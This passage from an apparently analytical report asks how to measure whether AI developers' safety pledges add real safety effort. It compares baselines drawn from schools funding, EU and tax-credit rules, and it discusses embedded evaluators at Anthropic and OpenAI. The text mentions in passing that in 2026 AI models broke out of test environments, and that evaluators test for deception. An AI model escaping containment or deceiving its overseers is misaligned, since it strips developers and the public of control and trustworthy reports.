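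The fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Mittendorf told Boston 25 News that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". Anthropic would still control any shares it moved into the fund, and the public would benefit only when the fund spent or gave away money. Unlike a foundation, the fund wouldn't have to pay out 5% a year, and it could disclose less. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of seeking public favor while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

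Katherina Rosqueta, who directs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, said the structure gives owners more flexibility. The fund could, for example, make payments directly to people who lose work because of AI, which a traditional charity couldn't do. Tax benefits don't explain the choice, since Anthropic can claim a deduction only after the shares go to a public charity. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he wouldn't get too excited until he saw what Anthropic did.

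Reputation is one plausible motive. Anthropic announced the fund while preparing to sell shares to the public and amid a growing backlash against AI. In a recent poll, 64% of American adults thought the technology was developing too fast. But new investors also need to know about the fund before they buy, which could also explain the timing. Telling them in advance partly answers Friedman's objection that executives give away other people's money.

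Anthropic has said that the fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving. This limit is useful, but the grants Bertrand and colleagues studied were ordinary charitable gifts. If the fund paid for job training in the district of a legislator working on an AI bill, it could win her goodwill without breaking the rule. A published list of grants would let outsiders look for such patterns.

So far Anthropic has named the labor market as a focus and hasn't reserved anything for AI safety research. Even 1% of a $50 billion fund would be $500 million, or 50 times the AI Safety Fund's stated minimum.

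Some of Anthropic's other giving is closer to its business. Under its Claude Corps programme, at least 400 nonprofits will receive $10,000 each, or at least $4 million in total, along with free credits to use Claude, according to Fortune (2026). The credits may be very useful to a small charity, but its staff also learn to use Anthropic's product, and Anthropic pays only for the computing power. Neither the cash nor the credits are money for AI safety, and an assessor should record them separately.

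### Outside grants compared with in-house research

A grant to outside safety researchers is more likely to be additional than most research inside a company. The donor can't direct the researchers to fix its own product, and its competitors can use whatever the researchers publish. These grants are also easier to check, because the recipient can confirm that the money arrived.

The donor still gets something in return, which may be a better reputation, contact with researchers it would like to hire or influence over which risks people study. It may also use the grant to replace safety work it would otherwise have funded directly. Suppose a developer gives $10 million to a university and cuts its own safety budget by $6 million. The researchers receive the full amount, but total safety spending rises by only $4 million. Rules against such substitution have to cover the developer's whole safety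 budget, because the grant looks the same with or without the cut.

A corporate gift can also displace other donors. In the same example, a philanthropist might have planned to give the university $3 million but decide that it no longer needs the money. If she gives it to another safety project, the field loses nothing. If she spends it on something else, the developer's $10 million gift has increased safety spending by only $1 million. A gift can instead attract donors by showing that a project is worth supporting. Rivals may also sometimes try to outdo each other. The day after Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk promised one SpaceX share to every child in America, though that promise has nothing to do with AI safety and it isn't known whether he would have made it anyway.

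Matching gifts raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer offers to match donations to a safety charity up to $5 million, and other donors give $5 million, which is $1 million more than they would have given without the offer. If the developer would otherwise have given nothing, the offer added $6 million. If it would have given its $5 million anyway, the offer added only $1 million, although the charity could truthfully report raising $10 million. In an employee matching scheme like Anthropic's, employees choose where the money goes, so an assessor would also need to know how much went to AI safety.

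Nobody appears to have measured displacement or matching effects for AI safety grants. A donor could provide some evidence by asking charities what other funding they expected before it offered a grant, then comparing that with what they received. The charities would have a reason to understate what they expected, so it would help to check their answers against their records from earlier years.

How much freedom the recipient has also matters. A developer that pays a university to run tests it needs for its next release is buying a service, even if it calls the payment a grant. A grant is more likely to be additional if the university chooses the question and can publish results that embarrass the donor, because few companies would fund such research to increase their sales.

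## How a baseline for a developer's safety effort could be built

A donor can't tell how much a grant added to a university's safety research without knowing what the university would have spent otherwise. Governments that give money to schools, poor regions or private laboratories have the same problem, and several have written rules to stop recipients from using the money in place of their own. These rules don't concern AI, so their relevance to safety pledges is an inference. But each rule needed a baseline, and experience with the rules has shown which kinds of baseline cause problems.

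### Rules that require money to be added

The rules exist because money is fungible, meaning that money given for one purpose can free the recipient's own money for another. Suppose a school district spends $5 million of its own on extra reading teachers for poor children, and the federal government gives it $2 million for the same purpose. The district could hire more reading teachers with the grant, or it could use the grant to pay the existing ones and spend the $2 million it saved on a stadium. In both cases, its accounts would show $2 million of federal money going to reading teachers.

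Since 1965 the US government has paid school districts extra money for disadvantaged children under a programme called Title I. The law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 20, §6321*, requires the money to supplement, not supplant, the state and local funds that pupils would have had "in the absence of such Federal funds". It also requires maintenance of effort, which uses the district's own past spending as a baseline. A district generally has to keep its spending from state and local sources at 90% or more of the previous year's level. This prevents sudden cuts, but a district that cut spending by 10% every year would pass each time, and after five years it would be spending 59% of what it started with.

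Officials used to look for substitution item by item. For example, they presumed that a district was breaking the rule if it used Title I money for something it had paid for with its own money the year before. Those presumptions no longer apply, according to the California Department of Education. A district now has to show that its method of dividing state and local money gives each Title I school everything it would get if it weren't in the programme. Federal guidance hosted by the South Carolina Department of Education calls such a method "Title I neutral". Districts still can't use the money for services that federal law requires anyway, according to the Oregon Department of Education. Similarly, a safety pledge shouldn't get credit for work that the law already requires.

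The newer test is easier to apply, because an official can check one formula instead of a reason for every teacher and textbook. The official can also compare a district's schools inside and outside the programme to see whether the formula treats them alike. A developer could use the same method by dividing its ordinary compute according to a rule that ignores the pledge, and then adding the pledged compute. But a developer has only one safety budget, so there is nothing to compare it with, and the developer could choose a rule that gives safety very little.

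Gordon (2003) measured how much Title I money actually added to school spending. The grants depend on the number of poor children in a district, so they changed sharply when the government released new census figures, regardless of the district's recent budget decisions. Gordon found that state and local revenue didn't respond at first, but within three years local governments had offset a substantial part of the change in their grants. An assessor who checked after one year would have missed this offset. A safety pledge needs checking for several years for the same reason.

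The European Union used a much broader baseline for the money it gives to poorer regions. Governments with many such regions agreed on a level of public investment with the European Commission and had to keep their average yearly investment at or above it. Because this was a national total, it depended heavily on the state of the economy. A government could miss its target in a recession even if it used all the EU money as intended, or meet it in a boom while cutting its own spending in the regions the money was meant for. The EU dropped the check from its rules for 2021 to 2027.

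Under the 1992 UN climate convention, rich countries agreed to provide "new and additional" money to developing countries, but they never agreed on a baseline for what counts as additional, so they could choose the one that suited them. Suppose a country gives $10 billion a year in foreign aid, including $1 billion for climate projects. It then raises the climate portion to $3 billion and keeps the total at $10 billion. It has added $2 billion if the baseline is its past climate spending, but nothing if the baseline is its past total aid, because the $2 billion was taken from other purposes such as health and education.

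The United States has also tried to reward companies only for research they would not otherwise have done. From 1981 it gave them a tax credit of 25% on research spending above a base, which was their average over the previous three years. If a company spent an extra $100 in one year, it received $25. But the extra spending also raised its base by $33.33 in each of the next three years, which reduced its credit by $8.33 a year, or $25 in total. A company that expected to claim the credit every year therefore gained little more than an interest-free loan.

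A baseline that rises with recent spending penalizes companies for doing more. At the end of the 1980s Congress removed this penalty for established companies by basing their baseline on the ratio of their research spending to sales in 1984–88, applied to their recent sales. But a fixed ratio goes out of date, and this one became a worse guide to companies' plans every year. In 2006 Congress added an option based on recent spending again.

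### One developer, four answers

Suppose a developer makes a safety pledge. Over the next two years, its R&D compute (computing power used for research and model development, not for serving customers) grows from 1,000 units a year to 3,000, and its safety compute grows from 60 units to 240. Meanwhile, its competitors raise safety's share of their R&D compute from 6% to 7%. An assessor examines the developer's projects one by one and finds that 150 of the 240 units were necessary for business or legal reasons.

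| Baseline | Safety compute expected without the pledge | Additional |
|---|---|---|
| Its own past level | 60 | 180 |
| Its own past share of R and D compute | 6% of 3,000 = 180 | 60 |
| The change among its peers | 7% of 3,000 = 210 | 30 |
| Project test | 150 | 90 |

Most of the difference comes from the company's growth. Keeping safety at 6% of a budget that tripled would have taken another 120 units, all of which are attributed to the pledge if spending is compared with its past level. The extra percentage point among the peers accounts for another 30 units. The remaining 30 units are the developer's increase beyond that of its peers.

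The project test implies that safety's share would have fallen from 6% to 5% without the pledge. That is plausible, since a company that triples its research may not need three times as many safety tests for each model. If so, the pledge added 30 units by keeping the share at 6% and another 60 by raising it to 8%.

An assessor should decide which baselines suit the company rather than average all four results. The average of 90 units would include the figure of 180, which is almost certainly too high for a company that has tripled in size.

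### How each baseline can mislead

A comparison with the developer's past level is the easiest to make because it needs only one earlier figure. It works reasonably well for a company whose size is stable, but it understates the effort of one that shrinks. If the developer's R&D compute halved to 500 units while safety stayed at 60, the comparison would show no additional work, although safety's share would have doubled to 12%. The company can also manipulate the starting figure. If it postponed 20 units of safety work from the base year until after the pledge, the baseline would fall to 40 and the pledge would appear to add at least 200 units. Using an average over several years would make this harder.

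Using the past share corrects for growth, but the assessor must also know the company's total R&D compute. If the developer relabelled 500 of its 3,000 units of R&D compute as product work, the baseline would fall from 180 to 150 and the calculated additional work would rise from 60 to 90. An honest company's starting share can also be wrong. Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its research compute went to safety came from a single week. If a developer reported 6% from a similar sample but the true share for the year was 5% or 7%, the additional work would be 90 or 30 units instead of 60.

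The peer baseline adds the change in competitors' shares to the developer's own starting share. A developer that began at 9% would have a baseline of 10%, not 7%. The method removes the effect of events that hit the whole industry, such as the 2026 incidents in which models broke out of test environments. It is also harder for one company to manipulate, provided the assessor chooses the peers in advance.

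But the data are poor. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that information on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Companies may also define safety work differently. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic classed compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. A rival that classed such compute as safety work would report a higher safety share for the same research. Comparing changes in the shares reduces this problem, as long as no company alters its definitions.

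The peer baseline also understates the pledge's effect if pledges caused some of the peers' growth. If they caused half of it, the baseline would be 6.5% of 3,000, or 195 units, and the developer's pledge would have added 45 units instead of 30. The error would be especially unfair to a company whose rivals raised their spending to copy it, because the more they followed its lead, the less credit it would get.

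For the project test, an assessor lists the developer's safety projects and asks whether each would have been justified on ordinary business or legal grounds. The 150 units in the example might consist of 70 for protecting products from misuse, 50 for legally required tests and 30 for monitoring the company's own AI agents. The other 90 might be long-term research that no customer or court was asking for. The assessor would need approval documents, budgets, customer contracts and some understanding of the law.

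The people who write a project's business case can make a profitable project look like a sacrifice by leaving out likely sales. Some owners of carbon offset projects seem to have skewed their investment forecasts in the same direction. An assessor could check whether the sales team was already promising customers the project's results.

The project test also fails to exclude work that the developer's leaders would have funded without the pledge because they believed in it. If such work accounts for 40 of the 90 units, the pledge added only 50. The assessor should also check whether any plan from before the pledge included the project or something like it.

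### Data that companies could collect

Much of the data could come from metrics already proposed for another purpose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026), a paper led by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, describes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is automating AI research and the effects of that automation. The paper doesn't discuss safety pledges, but four of its metrics would be useful for a baseline.

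| Metric | Use in a baseline | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by type of use | Past level, past share and peer comparison | Moderate to high | High |
| Number of researchers on each team | Shows safety work that uses little compute | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How researchers spend their time | Divides the work of people on mixed projects | Moderate | Low to moderate |
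| Compute's share of R and D spending | Combines compute and staff into one figure | High | Moderate |

The ratings are from Chan and colleagues, and the uses are inferences. The compute metric would need an extra category for safety research, because the paper proposes dividing compute among stages such as pretraining, evaluation, experiments and serving customers, and safety research could fall under several of these. Companies would have to mark safety jobs separately, perhaps with the labelling software the paper suggests.

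Compute alone gives an incomplete picture. Anthropic itself cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute doesn't directly show the total effort, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Suppose safety gets 8% of a developer's R and D compute but employs 20% of its researchers. If compute makes up 75% of R and D spending and staff the other 25%, then

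safety's share of spending = 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 20% = 11%

An assessor who looked only at compute would miss almost half of the spending. The error could also change over time. If the developer hired more safety researchers without giving them more chips, a compute baseline would show no additional effort.

Companies are reluctant to publish compute data because it can reveal to competitors how much compute they have and how productively they use it. Chan and colleagues suggested that governments collect such figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. This would suit a peer baseline, but with so few companies, even an average can reveal a lot. If three developers contributed to a published average, each could use its own figure to work out the average of the other two. Publishing a range, such as 6% to 8%, would reveal less.

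The paper also warned that companies would collect most of these data themselves, which makes the data difficult to verify. It proposed that outside organisations corroborate the figures, or that companies hire such organisations to collect them. Its concern was that companies might understate how much they had automated. A company that had made a safety pledge would instead be tempted to overstate its current safety work and understate its earlier work.

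### A workable procedure

The most useful step would be for the company to give an outside party a copy of its existing safety budget, and the plans behind it, before announcing its pledge. AI companies can revise their budgets every few months, so a single number would soon be out of date. A better record would show what the company planned to do at different sizes. The developer in the example might have planned 60 units of safety compute if its R and D compute stayed at 1,000 units, 110 if it reached 2,000 and 150 if it reached 3,000.

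A developer that knew the purpose of this record would have a reason to set the figures low. The outside assessor should therefore ask for documents that managers wrote for other reasons, such as hiring plans, chip orders and board papers. The assessor could also compare the developer's old plans with what it spent. If the developer had usually spent 20% more on safety than it planned, the assessor could raise the baseline from 150 units to 180, and the pledge would have added 60.

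None of this is possible for pledges that companies have already made, such as OpenAI's in 2023. An assessor would have to rely on old budgets and interviews, which are weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys about AI's effects on research. Getting such answers from managers about what their company would otherwise have spent would probably be harder.

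The company should then fix the period that the baseline covers. One choice is the average of the two years before managers began to discuss the pledge, so that they couldn't lower the baseline in preparation. The baseline shouldn't rise automatically with the company's new safety spending, which would repeat the mistake in the 1981 tax credit. But it will eventually go out of date, so a ten-year pledge might need a new project test halfway through, with the old baseline still applying to everything the company did before then.

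The pledge should also state whether the company is promising a total amount or an amount beyond what it is required to do, because a change in the law affects the two differently. If a new law requires 20 of the 90 units that passed the project test as additional, a company that promised a total of 240 units is still keeping its promise, but a company that promised 90 units beyond its requirements must add 20 more.

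After the pledge takes effect, outside evaluators would read the documents in which managers approved or rejected safety projects. The rejections may be more informative than the approvals. If managers turned down ten safety proposals for lack of compute in the year before the pledge and funded six of them in the year after, the pledge is a plausible cause, especially if managers cited it in the minutes. If every project approved after the pledge was already on the previous year's list of planned projects, the pledge probably added little. Evaluators should also check the rest of the safety budget, because the developer could meet the pledge by moving compute from other safety work.

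Finally, the assessor would publish a range and the reasons for it. For the developer in the example, the range might be 30 to 90 units out of 240. The 180 units from the past level would appear separately, with a note that R and D compute had tripled. Even a range this wide would be enough to reject a claim by the developer that its pledge had added 150 units.

Anthropic could publish such a figure in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to issue every year. The report is meant to show the company's progress toward its charter and includes a commentary from its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The range would be more credible if the assessor wrote the section containing it and the company couldn't edit that section.

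### Protecting companies that started early

Most of these measures would penalise a company that started early. Suppose another company also has 3,000 units of R&D compute and has devoted 9% of it, or 270 units, to safety for years. If it pledges to continue and does so, it gets no credit when its past share is the baseline.

The assessor could use an older baseline, but only if the company could show that it raised its spending because of an earlier public commitment. If safety had been 5% of R&D compute before that commitment, the baseline would be 150 units and the company could claim up to 120. If the company's leaders had raised the share out of conviction, the earlier commitment would have added nothing either, and the older baseline would reward the company only for making an announcement.

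Maintenance of effort is a simpler form of protection. An early mover could promise not to let safety's share fall below 9%, and the assessor would report each year whether the company had kept the promise. Unlike the floor in the schools rule, this floor should be tied to a fixed starting point. If the share fell to 7% at similar companies during a downturn but stayed at 9% at this one, the promise might have preserved as much as 60 units. The assessor's report should also give the company's total safety effort next to the additional amount, so that readers don't mistake a small addition for a small effort.

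### Embedded evaluators as a source of evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The evaluators would judge whether models and safeguards are safe, but they could also provide evidence about what a pledge changed.

So far, Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further. Six people from METR have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

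Evaluators could see a developer's budgets and publish only a range for the baseline, which could solve part of the problem with commercial secrets. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported a similar arrangement. Anthropic considers some information about its compute too sensitive to publish, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Those evaluators are already due to monitor how Anthropic allocates its compute.

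Even METR can't see everything the project test would require. It has no access to customer data, details of the models' architecture or legally privileged information. The privileged information matters most here, because a company's lawyers may have written the clearest account of which safety work the law required. Without it, an evaluator could judge a project's business case from internal documents but would have to work out independently whether the law required the project.

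OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive unreleased model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to researchers. The list doesn't mention budgets or records of how managers approved projects. The assignments are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception.

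Access to staff could be as important as access to documents, because an engineer might say in private that a supposedly new project had been on the schedule for a year. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

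Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for controlling so much of what the assessors see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was more positive about the choice of assessors and the value of their work, but agreed that the programme didn't meet Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. The company's control over access is a serious weakness for a baseline, because a company could show evaluators every project it attributes to its pledge and leave out older plans that already included those projects.

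None of the agreements appears to task evaluators with estimating what a safety pledge added. The evaluating organisations would need a wider assignment and probably different staff. METR's researchers know how to test a model, but reading a budget and spotting a missing business case is closer to an accountant's work. A team with both skills would be best, because an accountant might not realise that a project described as interpretability research was mainly fixing a product fault.

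### What it would cost and what companies could still hide

The assessment itself would be cheap compared with the spending it covers. If two accountants and two AI researchers worked on it for three months a year, it would cost $500,000 a year, assuming $500,000 per person per year. That is about 0.14% of the $356 million that Anthropic, by a rough estimate, spent on safety compute in the first half of 2026. Marking safety jobs and maintaining the records might take two of the company's engineers full-time, or another $1 million a year on the same assumption. The company would also risk having its plans leak.

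Qualified people may be harder to find than money. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, but that money has to cover many other projects, and some of its reviews inside companies have been done by one or two people in three weeks. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's July incident had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'. There should be far fewer budget papers and project approvals to review, so people could read them themselves.

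Companies could still hide a good deal. Managers may agree on a plan in conversation and write it down only after the pledge. Once they know outsiders will read their memos, they may also describe ordinary product work as a sacrifice for safety, so documents from before the pledge are more trustworthy than later ones. But a company could withhold some of those earlier documents without an evaluator noticing. It could also run capability research on rented chips that its records don't cover, which would make safety's share look larger than it was.

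The quality of the work is even harder to check. A developer could keep 100 people on its safety teams while moving the ten best to product development and replacing them with beginners. Its headcount and compute would look the same, but its safety research would be weaker. Chan and colleagues proposed tracking researchers' seniority and performance as well as their number, which might reveal such a change. But they acknowledged that performance is hard to measure in research, where someone may produce little for a long time before an important discovery.
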